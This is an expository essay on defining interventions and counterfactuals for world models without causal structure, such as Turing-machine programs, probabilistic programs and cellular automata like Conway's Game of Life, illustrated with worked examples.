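# Defining interventions and counterfactuals on world models without causal structure

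## What a causal model provides and a bare program does not

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as "the patient would have lived if the doctor had withheld the drug". The standard way to give such claims an exact meaning is a causal model, which lists the variables of a situation and specifies how each one depends on the others. A world model is any object that generates predictions about a world, and many world models contain no such list. Examples include a computer program that reproduces a stream of observations, a grid of cells that evolves by a fixed rule, and a neural network that continues a text or a video.

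The meaning of "if this had been different" is much less clear for a world model without causal structure than for one with it. This matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some proposals define a system's goal by what would have happened had things been different.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The usual formal object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things:

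- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model itself determines;
- a function for each variable in V, which computes it from its direct causes and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

Running the model means drawing values for U and evaluating the functions in order, causes before effects. The value of U determines all the other variables. All the randomness is therefore in U, which is why people often call it the noise.

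The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to 1 by some outside means, we represent this by replacing the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and solving again. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because we have removed the equation that tied the flame to it, and its own equation doesn't include the flame.

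An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, leaves every other equation and the noise distribution unchanged, and recomputes the variables. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes it as the minimal change to the model that makes the "if" clause of a counterfactual true.

Unlike intervening, conditioning leaves the model unchanged and discards the runs in which X did not equal x. The two can give opposite answers, as in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues. A quarter of the patients in a population have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, which in this model only resistant people develop. Resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. The drug lowers survival overall, since do(drug=1), which gives it to everyone regardless of symptoms, leaves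 25% alive, while do(drug=0) leaves 40% alive. Conditioning makes the drug look helpful, with 74% survival among those who took it and 32% among those who did not, because most of the patients who took it were resistant. Intervening removes this link between resistance and treatment.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

An intervention answers a question about a fresh case. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened, and the evidence from that case matters. Pearl's procedure for combining the evidence e with the change has three steps:

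1. Abduction: use e to update the distribution of the noise, from P(u) to P(u|e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X by X=x.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the changed equations and the updated noise.

*Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), contains a small medical model. One patient in a hundred has a rare condition. A treated patient goes blind if and only if they have the condition, and an untreated patient goes blind if and only if they don't. A fair coin decides who gets the treatment, so the overall probability that a patient goes blind is 0.5. Under do(treatment=1) the probability falls to 0.01, so treating everyone is an excellent policy.

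Now take one patient who received the treatment and went blind. In the abduction step, we infer that this patient has the rare condition, because only that condition blinds a treated patient. In the action step, we set the treatment to 0. In the prediction step, we conclude that this patient would not have gone blind, because an untreated patient with the condition keeps their sight. Yet do(treatment=0) applied to a fresh patient causes blindness 99% of the time. The answers differ because the counterfactual reuses the noise that we inferred from the actual run.

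Ordinary language has a related distinction, which Pearl illustrates with two sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Most people accept the first and reject the second. To evaluate the first, we take Oswald's innocence as new evidence and keep Kennedy's death as a known fact, whereas for the second we change the model and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

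### Two programs with the same output

Suppose program A flips a fair coin, stores the result as X and copies X to Y. Program B stores the result as Y and copies Y to X. Both produce X=Y=1 half the time and X=Y=0 the other half, so we can't tell them apart from their output, however many times we run them. Conditioning doesn't help either, since in both programs every run with X=1 also has Y=1.

Intervening does distinguish the two programs. In program A, do(X=1) replaces the coin flip with the constant 1, and the next line copies that 1 to Y, so Y=1 is certain. In program B, do(X=1) replaces only the copying line and leaves the coin flip for Y in place, so Y is 1 with probability 1/2.

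The two programs also give different counterfactuals. Suppose a run produced X=Y=1, and we ask what Y would have been had X been 0. In program A, Y would have been 0. In program B, we infer by abduction that the coin came up 1, and since changing X does not affect the coin, Y would still have been 1. This answer is certain, whereas setting X to 0 in a fresh run of program B leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1.

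A third program, C, flips a hidden coin and copies the result to both X and Y. Suppose the coin lands 1 with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that conditioning on X=1 makes Y=1 certain, while do(X=1) leaves the probability of Y=1 at p. With a fair coin, the three programs compare as follows.

| Program | Y=1, given X=1 | Y=1, under do(X=1) | X=1, under do(Y=1) |
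|---|---|---|---|
| A: flip X, copy to Y | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B: flip Y, copy to X | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C: flip a hidden coin, copy to both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two models can make all the same predictions about observations but different predictions about the effects of interventions. There are theorems about how much the observational predictions determine these effects under various assumptions.

When a program's code is readable, it can be used to define interventions because it shows which variable comes from which. *Patterns of inference*, in the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, teaches intervention as editing a program and conditioning as filtering its runs. In its medical example, forcing the line for "cold" to be true makes a cough more likely, but forcing the line for "cough" to be true doesn't change the chance of a cold. For programs with loops and branches, *Causal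 Graphs vs. Causal Programs* gives the rule of replacing every assignment of X with X=x. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* formally defines intervention for Turing machines.

All of these start from a program in which someone has already marked out X. Without those marks, setting X to 1 can be ambiguous. For example, a machine might read one random bit and print it twice, with "X" being just a name for the first printed bit. Setting X to 1 could mean overwriting the first bit after the machine has printed it, which leaves the second bit unchanged. It could also mean overwriting the random bit before the machine reads it, so that the second bit is also 1. Both edits are sensible, and the machine's behaviour does not determine which one is meant.

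A program's structure can also differ from the structure of the world it predicts. A program that forecasts storms well may compute the storm from the barometer reading because that order of calculation is convenient. Editing the reading will then produce a storm in the program, even though barometer readings don't cause storms in the world.

### Three kinds of world model

The oldest of the three is a hypothesis in the form of a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a theory of ideal prediction with such hypotheses. In the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents, it assigns a string of bits x the weight M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x and ℓ(p) is the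 length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is b is then M(xb)/M(x). Short programs dominate the sum, since each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that if a k-bit description generates the sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence. No computer can run the method exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that always continues with a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns that sequence, although a program generates it. Computers can only approximate M, with better and better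 estimates.

For counterfactuals, the important feature of this theory is that a program's weight depends only on its length and output. Sterkenburg also describes a version that averages over computable probability distributions instead of programs. In that version, programs A and B count as one hypothesis because they define the same distribution.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every tick, a fixed rule computes each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, where cells are either alive or dead. The causal structure is clear at the level of cells, because the direct causes of a cell's new state are the earlier states the rule uses to compute it. But people who study these systems mostly care about larger patterns, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid in the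 Game of Life, and the rule contains no equation for a glider.

Learned simulators are trained networks that generate continuations of a world, such as the next words of a text, the next frames of a video, or the next positions of a set of objects. They are the least transparent of the three. A programmer can delete a ball from a hand-written physics engine because the ball is an item in the code, but a trained network contains a huge quantity of numbers, none of which is labeled "ball".

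### What a definition must supply

Any definition of an intervention or a counterfactual on a world model without causal structure has to specify which parts of the model count as variables, how to change a part, what to hold fixed, and how the change spreads. A structural causal model comes with all four, which is why the do-operator looks so simple.

The most basic thing a causal model provides and a bare program does not is a choice of variables. A Turing machine's tape cells, head position, internal state and output could all serve as variables. But people usually ask about high-level variables, such as a message or an action, each value of which can be realised by a vast number of low-level states. Asking about such a variable requires an abstraction map, a function that takes each low-level state to the variable's value. The map gives the variable's value in a given state, but it doesn't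 determine how to set that value. If a million tape configurations all amount to "the message was no", somebody still has to decide which of them to write onto the tape.

That decision and the choice between a one-time edit and a clamp both concern how to change a part. A one-time edit alters the state at one step and then lets the usual rules apply, while a clamp holds the part at its new value throughout. If a program rewrites X on every pass through a loop, the next pass may overwrite a one-time edit to X but not a clamp.

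Defining an intervention on X as any change that disturbs only X and whatever depends on X can be circular, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* In their example, the data on two correlated quantities, Q and R, fit "R is Q plus noise" and "Q is half of R plus noise" equally well. Forcing R to 5 leaves the average of Q at 0 if Q causes R, but moves it to 2.5 if R causes Q. A character in the paper forces R to 5 and finds Q stuck at 1. A friend who believes that Q causes R replies that he must have changed Q too, so his action was not an intervention on R alone. With that defence available, no experiment can count against the friend's model. The paper is about causal models of real systems, but programs raise the same problem, because a rule for editing X that refers to the effects of X assumes what it is supposed to define.

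Deciding what to hold fixed in a counterfactual is mostly a matter of deciding which random draws to keep. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a game of chance, where working out how the game would have gone requires knowing whether the die would have landed the same way. Pearl's procedure carries over whatever can be inferred about the noise from the evidence. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) uses a different rule in a model of how people judge what caused what. To test whether one ball knocked another through a gate, the model removes the first ball from a physics simulation and adds random disturbances to the second ball's motion, but only from the moment the simulation diverges from what actually happened. If the second ball then misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model assigns 75%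 confidence to the first ball being the cause. Both rules are noise couplings, which are assumptions about which random draws the actual and hypothetical runs share. The copying programs show how much the choice of coupling can change the answer. After a run of program B with X=Y=1, setting X to 0 and keeping the coin leaves Y at 1 for certain, while flipping the coin again leaves it at 1 only half the time.

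In a structural causal model, a change spreads only from causes to effects. If someone had intervened to make the meat rare, the flame would have been just as high. A program has only its order of computation, which may or may not follow the order of causes. In a text simulator, a change may even spread from effects to causes. If we add "the street was wet" to a story, the network may well go on to generate text about the rain that fell that morning.

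## Interventions on Turing machines and other programs

We can intervene on a program by holding a value fixed for the whole run, changing it at a single step, or overriding what a function call returns. These methods can give different results for the same program, and each can give different results for two programs that compute the same function.

### Clamping variables on a tape

Icard defines an intervention on a Turing machine as a rewriting of the machine. The machine's tape holds the values of infinitely many variables, X0, X1, X2 and so on, and a fixed code assigns each tape cell to one variable. Each value is a whole number stored as a row of 1s, so a variable whose cells contain 1, 1, 1 and then only 0s has the value 3. The machine starts from some initial values and changes them as it runs. Its output is whatever values are on the tape when it halts.

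To set some of the variables to chosen values, we turn the machine into a new one in two steps:

1. Add instructions at the start that write the chosen values onto the tape.
2. Before every original instruction, add a check of whether the current cell belongs to one of the chosen variables. If it doesn't, the machine carries out the instruction as before. If it does, the machine changes its internal state and moves its head as usual, but leaves the contents of the cell alone.

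This clamps the variable, and any further writes to it by the program have no effect. A computer can do the rewriting automatically for any machine and any list of values, so a person only has to supply the code that specifies which cells belong to which variable.

### A law that clamped programs can break

Icard illustrates the definition with a story about three neighbours. Bea and Cam are each willing to come to Alf's aid in an emergency, but each prefers to stay at home if the other is going. Each of them looks once to see whether the other is there, and then gets ready and goes without looking again. The program has five variables, which all start at 0. A stands for Alf being in trouble, B for Bea going to Alf, C for Cam going, D for Bea's intention to go and E for Cam's. The program has four lines:

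1. If A=1 and C=0, set D to 1.
2. If A=1 and B=0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to D.
4. Set C to E.

The table follows the program through two interventions.

| After line | Under do(A=1) | Under do(A=1, B=1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D=1 | D=1 |
| 2 | E=1, because B is still 0 | E=0, because B is already 1 |
| 3 | B=1 | B=1 (clamped) |
| 4 | C=1 | C=0 |

If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go to help. If Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would stay at home. Both statements sound right for the story, but no structural causal model with these variables can make both true. Such models obey composition, the law that if do(A=1) leads to B=1 and C=1, then do(A=1, B=1) also leads to C=1. The law holds because the result of an intervention is a solution to a set of equations, and if B is already 1 in that solution, replacing B's equation with "B=1" leaves the solution intact.

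A program runs its lines in order rather than solving them all at once. Under do(A=1), B is 0 when line 2 reads it and becomes 1 only at line 3. If B is instead clamped to 1 from the start, line 2 reads 1, even though B ends at 1 in both runs.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, accept that separate variables for separate times would remove the conflict. We could then ask about B before line 2, where setting it to 1 keeps Cam at home, or about B after line 3, where setting it to 1 changes nothing. But they think requiring this timing information in every case is too strict, and they point out that it may be unavailable. An image generator asked for a cityscape might produce one with clouds and a blue sky, yet produce no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. We may not know in what order the generator determines these features. For a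 program whose code we can read, though, time stamps are easy to add, and without them "if Bea were going to help" is ambiguous.

Very few general laws hold for clamped programs. Clamping A to 1 makes A equal to 1, and whatever follows logically from the results of an intervention is also true under that intervention. Further laws apply to programs that are deterministic or that always halt. Ibeling and Icard show why so few laws hold in general by writing a program that detects interventions on itself. The program flips a variable, reads it back, and then restores it. If the flip had no effect, the variable must be clamped. After testing every relevant variable, the program can run a different routine for each combination of clamps. Clamping a variable to the value it would have had anyway can therefore change the values of other variables.

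Nobody is likely to deliberately build such a test into a world model, but ordinary code is sensitive to clamping for a similar reason. It often writes a value and relies on finding it there later. Suppose a program swaps X and Y by copying X to a temporary variable Z, copying Y to X, and then copying Z to Y. If Z is clamped at 0, the first copy fails, and the program ends with Y=0 and the old value of X lost. If Z has no meaning outside the program, this result is a malfunction, not a meaningful counterfactual.

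### The causal graphs of programs

Clamping also lets us extract a causal graph from a program. In Icard's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if we can hold every variable except Y fixed and get a different final value of Y by changing only the value at which we hold X. In the story about Alf, A is a direct cause of D and E but not of B or C, which it affects only through the neighbours' intentions. The graph also contains a loop in which B affects E, E affects C, C affects D, and D affects B.

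No general method can decide whether one variable directly causes another. If X causes Y, we can discover this by trying pairs of interventions until a pair gives different values of Y, but if X doesn't cause Y, the search may never end, so the question is only semi-decidable. To prove that no method works in every case, Icard considers a program that feeds X1 into another machine and writes the result to X2. X1 causes X2 unless that machine computes a constant function, and no general method can decide whether a machine does that.

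He then shows that programs can have exactly those causal graphs that are computably enumerable, meaning that some computer program can list all the arrows, one at a time. Every program's graph is enumerable because the search through pairs of interventions will eventually list each arrow. Conversely, he shows how to build a program that has any given enumerable graph. The program finds the first two variables that aren't 0 and uses the value of the first to choose which direction of arrow to look for. It then searches the list of arrows and copies one variable to the other only if it finds that arrow. Requiring a model to be a program therefore rules out very little. A program's graph can have loops, infinitely many variables, and variables with infinitely many causes.

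Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can always determine whether even a single counterfactual is true, that is, whether a given machine will halt with a given result under a given intervention. It is much easier to check whether a finite list of counterfactual claims could all be true of the same program. That problem is NP-complete, like checking whether a formula of propositional logic can be true.

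### Programs that use random bits

To model chance, we give the machine a second tape of fair coin flips, which it can read but not change. Once the flips are fixed, they determine everything the machine does, with or without an intervention. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, uses this to define the probability of a counterfactual as the proportion of random tapes on which it is true. The actual and counterfactual runs use the same tape, which provides the noise coupling.

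Icard's example is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 1 and the hare at position 0. At each step, the tortoise moves forward by 1. The hare stays put with probability 3/4, and otherwise jumps forward 1 to 7 places, with each distance equally likely. The program has a separate variable for each animal's position at each step, and it halts once the hare catches up with or passes the tortoise.

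The hare catches up by step 2 with probability about 0.36. It can do so at step 1 by jumping at least 2 places, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7, or about 0.21. The remaining probability, about 0.14, comes from catching up at step 2. Now suppose we clamp the hare's position at step 1 to 1. The tortoise is at 3 after step 2, so the hare again needs a jump of at least 2. The probability of catching up by then falls to about 0.21 because the intervention removes the chance of a long first jump. Conditioning on the hare being at 1 after step 1 gives the same 0.21, because nothing in the program influences both that position and the later jumps.

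For a counterfactual, we start with a race that has already happened:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hare, actual race | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hare, if it had not moved at step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the actual race the hare caught up at step 3. From the positions we can infer that it jumped 1 place at step 1, stayed put at step 2 and jumped 3 places at step 3. If we keep these draws but hold the hare at 0 at step 1, it reaches only 3 by step 3, when the tortoise is at 4, so it would not have caught up by then. The actual race ended at step 3, so there is no draw to reuse for step 4. The tortoise would then be at 5, and the hare would need a jump of at least 2, which has probability 3/14, or about 0.21. In a fresh race with the hare held at 0 at step 1, the probability of catching up by step 4 is about 0.38. The counterfactual probability is lower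 because we know how the draws at steps 2 and 3 came out.

Clamping helps keep the two runs aligned in this example. The machine still reads the random bits for the hare's first jump but doesn't record the result, so the later jumps use the same bits as before. If we had deleted the jump from the program, the machine would have used the bits meant for the first jump to decide the second.

Programs can also handle counterfactuals that change how many things exist. In another of Icard's examples, students taking an exam are prepared if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. Given that all the students were prepared, we can ask whether another five would have been too. The program draws the number of students, N, then loops to create variables for each student. Changing N to N+5 makes the loop create variables for five more.

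The answer depends on why everyone was prepared. If some mechanism guarantees as many spare pencils as students, the extra students would certainly have been prepared. If there is no such mechanism, and spare pencils are usually scarce and students rarely bring their own, there probably happened to be enough, and five more students would probably have been too many. If we don't know whether the mechanism exists, the fact that everyone was prepared is evidence for it, and the probability that the extra students would have been prepared lies in between. The five new students have no counterparts in the actual run, so the program has to draw at random whether they brought pencils.

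### When programs and equations agree

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, identify a class of programs that behave exactly like structural causal models. A program belongs to this class if it meets four conditions:

- It writes a value for each variable at most once and never erases it.
- Clamping variables to the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- We can compute a time for each variable such that variables influence only later ones.
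- Every variable eventually gets a value, whatever computable intervention we make.

Every program of this kind has a computable structural causal model that gives the same result under every computable intervention, and vice versa. To get the equation for X from the program, we clamp all the other variables at some set of values and run the program until it writes X. Doing this for every set of values gives X as a function of the other variables. To get a program from the equations, we write a loop that computes each variable in turn from its equation, first computing any earlier variables the equation needs. The law of composition holds for this class.

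The program about Alf falls outside the class because it overwrites B and C, which already had the value 0, and because the loop in its graph means its variables can't be ordered in time. The program that tests for clamps is also outside it, since it has to write to the same variable more than once. The race between the tortoise and the hare has a separate variable for each position at each step, and it would qualify if it kept recording positions after the hare caught up. Ibeling and Icard also include feedforward neural networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, in the class.

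These conditions suggest preparing a program for causal questions by recording each new value in a new variable instead of overwriting the old one. This restores the usual laws, but we then have to say which step we mean when we ask, for example, what would happen "if Bea were going to help."

### Editing a value at one step

Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, include the time of a change in the definition of an intervention. In their models, each variable's next value depends on the current values of a few variables. The intervention do(Yⁿ ← y) sets Y to y at step n, and Y follows its usual equation again from the next step on.

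Changing a variable once can have a very different effect from clamping it. Suppose a program starts with X=0, adds 1 to X on every pass through a loop, and halts when X reaches 10. If we change X from 2 to 5 after the second pass, as if the count had jumped ahead, the program halts after seven passes instead of ten. If we clamp X at 5, the counter is stuck and the program never halts.

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their models can simulate any Turing machine, provided they have infinitely many variables. One variable holds the machine's internal state. The others hold the symbols on the tape, numbered by their position relative to the machine's head. X₀ is the symbol under the head, X₁ the one to its right and X₋₁ the one to its left. When the head moves one cell to the right, every symbol's number goes down by one, so the equations give each variable the old value of its right-hand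 neighbour, except for X₋₁, which gets the symbol the head has just written.

This numbering means that the same variable refers to different cells at different times. The cell that is X₅ at the start becomes X₃ after the head has moved right twice, so edits to X₅ at step 0 and at step 2 change two different cells. To edit one particular cell at step 100, we need to know where the head will be by then, and that may depend on our earlier edits. If we clamped X₅ while the head moved steadily to the right, the clamp would write the chosen symbol into one new cell after another. Icard's clamp holds a fixed cell, which we can't do by clamping a single relative variable to a constant value while the head is moving. A model with one variable for each fixed cell, plus variables that mark where the head is, would avoid the problem.

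One-time edits work well for questions about the input. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a machine that accepts a string of bits only if 0s and 1s alternate. It accepts 0101. Setting X₁ to 0 at step 0 turns the input into 0001, which the machine rejects, so the second bit was a cause of the acceptance. One-time edits can also model soft errors, in which cosmic rays or radioactive decay flip a bit in a computer's memory without damaging the hardware. A one-time edit describes this exactly, because the program can overwrite the corrupted bit later. A clamp would better model a memory cell that had broken permanently.

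Fixing the times also makes some questions decidable. To find out whether certain values at given steps caused another value at a given step, we only have to run the machine for a limited number of steps under each alternative. But it is undecidable whether an edit would make a Turing machine *eventually* reach a certain state, because when that state is a final one, this amounts to asking whether the machine would ever halt.

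No finite list of one-time edits can reproduce a permanent change. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a single variable whose equation always returns 1. We can force the variable to 0 for any finite number of steps, but it will return to 1 afterward. They therefore propose structure interventions, which change an equation's output for one or more combinations of inputs from a given step onward. Setting every output to 0 keeps the variable at 0 from then on, while changing only some outputs alters how the variable responds to those inputs and no others, as a software patch might. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a broader notion, the "interventional", which is any operation that turns one causal model into another. Its example is making one gate in a logic circuit work as a different kind of gate.

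### Overriding a function call

Programmers usually think in terms of functions, not tape cells. A common example is the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. We can define it by f(0) = 1 and f(n) = n × f(n−1) for n > 0. To compute f(5), the program calls f(4), which calls f(3), and so on down to f(0).

We can draw this computation as a causal graph, with a node for each intermediate result and arrows to it from the values used to compute it. Every call to f adds a copy of the same small subgraph, which contains a test of whether n is 0, a multiplication and a link to the next copy. The full graph is infinite because the definition of f always refers to another call, but a short description can specify it, since all the copies are alike. The computation can still finish, because the call with n=0 returns 1 without using any later copies.

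With this graph we can ask what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. We replace the result of the call f(3), which is 6, with 11 and leave the rest of the graph alone. Then f(4) is 4 × 11 = 44, and f(5) is 5 × 44 = 220 instead of 120. We don't have to work out what arithmetic would be like if 1 × 2 × 3 were 11, because we have only changed one node in one computation. If the program called f(3) in several places, we would also have to choose between changing one call and changing all of them, which matters a great deal for logical counterfactuals.

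*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel et al., 2021) presents OmegaC, a programming language whose do-operator can override any named variable, including one that stands for a function. Most languages make this difficult because they compute values as soon as they can. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then y to x+1. By the time we ask what y would have been if x had been −1, the computer has stored y as the number 1, with no record that it was computed from x.

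OmegaC delays the calculation. It stores y as the formula x+1, together with a record of what x meant when the program defined y. The do-operator copies these records, replaces the definition of x wherever it occurs, and then computes y. Here the answer is 0, while the original y remains 1. The new definition of x can be a constant, another random variable or a function of the old x, so we can also ask what would have happened if x had been twice as large.

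The operator gives full counterfactuals when combined with conditioning. In one example, a player picks a number, the computer draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The player picks 1 and loses, and the counterfactual is whether picking 4 would have won. Since the player lost, the computer must have drawn 3, 4, 5 or 6. Picking 4 wins against the first three, so it would have won with probability 3/4. In a new game, picking 4 wins with probability only 3/7.

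Tavares and colleagues also apply the method to a simulated road accident. From a single video frame of a car about to hit a pedestrian, the program infers how the car was probably moving and reruns the scene with the car at the speed limit. The car still hits the pedestrian with high probability.

An intervention in such a language can change what each random draw is used for. Tavares and colleagues describe a program that uses its first five random numbers as the digits of a number and its sixth as a scale factor. If we ask what would have happened with only four digits, the program uses the fifth random number, which was a digit in the actual run, as the scale factor. OmegaC avoids this by labelling each draw with the place in the code where it is made and the number of earlier draws made there. The scale factor then stays the same however many digits there are. For this example, this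 is a better noise coupling than a single tape of random bits, but which draws correspond depends on the layout of the code.

### One function, two programs

All these methods give answers about a particular program, but many programs can compute the same function. For example, one loop can compute 5 factorial by multiplying upward from 1, and another can do it by multiplying downward from 5. In each loop, we change the third value to 11 and let the loop continue.

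| Order of multiplication | Values along the way | Result after changing the third value to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 | 11 × 4 × 5 = 220 |
| Downward | 5, 20, 60, 120, 120 | 11 × 2 × 1 = 22 |

Both loops return the same answer for every input, but only the upward loop can be used to work out what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. It agrees with the recursive definition, because its third value is the factorial of 3. The downward loop never computes the factorial of 3 on the way to f(5), so it contains no value that could be set to 11.

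Smaller differences in the code can also affect which interventions are possible. In OmegaC, we cannot intervene on x+2 in the expression 2 × (x+2), because x+2 has no name. If we rewrite the program to define y as x+2 and return 2 × y, we can intervene on y, even though the program computes the same result.

Tavares and colleagues prove a stronger result using two short functions that each take another function and return its value at 0. The first computes the value only when it is needed, while the second computes it in advance and stores it. Without the do-operator, no surrounding program can distinguish them. But suppose the value is that of a variable p, and an intervention changes p from 0 to 1 after the second function stores the value but before it is used. The first function then returns 1 and the second returns 0.

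Compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, routinely calculate values early, reorder steps and remove unneeded variables to save time. A correct compiler preserves a program's output on every input, but it can still change what the output would have been if an intermediate value had been different.

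## Changing the state of a cellular automaton

The definition of a cellular automaton specifies its intermediate values, whereas two programs can compute the same function through different ones. These values are the states of the cells at each tick, and the rule determines which depend on which. Changing one cell therefore has an exact meaning. It is harder to work out what happened before the change and to deal with patterns made of many cells.

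### Cells, ticks and causes

To write an automaton's rule as an equation, we list the relative positions n₁, …, nₖ of the cells it reads, such as "one cell to the left". This list is the neighbourhood. If s(c, t) is the state of cell c at tick t and f is the update function, then

s(c, t+1) = f(s(c+n₁, t), …, s(c+nₖ, t)).

All cells update at once, using the same f. In Conway's Game of Life, the neighbourhood is the cell itself and the eight cells around it. A live cell stays alive if two or three of those eight are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of the eight are alive.

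To get a structural causal model, we treat each cell at each tick as a separate variable. The cells at the first tick are the background variables, and f is the equation for all the others. The causal graph has no loops because every arrow runs from one tick to the next. In Life, each variable has nine direct causes and nine direct effects, so a change to one cell can spread by at most one cell per tick in any direction. After n ticks, its effects lie within a square 2n+1 cells wide.

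To set cell c to a new state at tick t, we replace one equation and run the rule forward from there. If we know the whole grid, there is no hidden noise to infer, and the counterfactual has a single answer.

### Two edits in the Game of Life

The simplest stable pattern in Life is the block, a 2×2 square of live cells on an otherwise empty grid. Suppose we kill the bottom right cell. The other three each have two live neighbours, so they survive. The dead corner has three live neighbours, so it comes back to life. Every other dead cell touches at most two live ones and stays dead. After one tick, the grid is the same as it would have been without the edit.

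If we clamp the corner dead instead, the other three cells survive as an L shape for as long as the clamp lasts.

The blinker is a row of three live cells. Its middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the two end cells have one each and die. The cells just above and below the middle each touch three live cells and come to life. The row has become a column, and one tick later it is a row again. If we kill the right-hand cell of the row, the remaining two cells have one live neighbour each and die. No dead cell touches three live ones, so the grid is empty from the next tick on. Making the same edit one tick later, when the blinker is a column, changes nothing because that cell is already dead.

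Questions about whole patterns are less clear. To ask what would have happened without the block, we have to kill at least two of its four cells, because the block repairs itself if we kill only one. There are eleven ways to do this, and on an otherwise empty grid they all have the same result after one tick. If a glider is passing close by, any remaining cells could affect it before they die, so the answer might depend on which edit we choose. The rule gives no reason to prefer one edit, and choosing one requires a map from cells to high-level variables.

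### What happens to the past

These edits left the earlier states unchanged and broke the rule once. Under the rule, the grid before the edit produces an intact block, but the block in the edited grid is missing a corner. Someone might instead keep the rule at every tick and ask which earlier states would have produced the edited grid.

Suppose a cellular automaton is a row of cells that is endless in both directions, and its history has no first tick. At each tick, every cell copies the previous state of its left-hand neighbour, so the whole pattern moves one place to the right. There are three ways to make cell 0 different at tick 0.

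| What we keep | Where the rule fails | Which cells differ |
|---|---|---|
| The past | On the step into tick 0, at cell 0 | Cell 0 at tick 0, cell 1 at tick 1, cell 2 at tick 2, and so on |
| The future | On the step out of tick 0, at cell 1 | Cell 0 at tick 0, cell −1 at tick −1, cell −2 at tick −2, and so on |
| The rule | Nowhere | All of the above |

If we keep the rule, an unbounded diagonal of earlier cells has to change. This rule is reversible, meaning every state of the row has exactly one predecessor, so the altered past is unique. Under an irreversible rule, there may be many possible pasts or none. In Life, for example, a block could have come from a block or from any of the four L shapes made by removing a corner.

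Changing a cell can produce a state with no possible past. In one automaton, for example, a cell is 1 at the next tick exactly when it and its right-hand neighbour are both 1 now. A row of all 1s stays that way forever. If we change one cell to 0, the row contains 1, 0, 1, which no earlier row can produce. The first 1 requires the first and second cells to have been 1, and the last 1 requires the third and fourth to have been 1. The second and third cells were therefore both 1, so the middle cell would now be 1, not 0.

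States without a predecessor are called Garden of Eden states, because they can occur only at the beginning. Edward Moore proved in 1962 that an automaton on a grid has such states whenever two states that differ in only finitely many cells lead to the same next state. Life meets this condition, since an empty grid and a grid with one live cell both become empty.

We could still keep the rule by letting other cells change too. In the row of 1s, a 0 at the start spreads one cell to the left per tick. For a cell to be 0 after t ticks without breaking the rule, it must be in a run of at least t+1 cells that are all 0. So supposing that one cell had been 0 at tick 1,000 means changing at least 1,001 cells.

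### Small miracles

Philosophers have long debated the same choice for our own world, assuming that its laws are deterministic. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr, 2016) uses the example of blinking. Suppose you didn't blink a moment ago. It seems that if you had blinked, the distant past and the laws of nature would have been the same. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws imply that you didn't blink. So if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked. To avoid this absurd conclusion, we have to accept that either the distant past or the laws would have been different.

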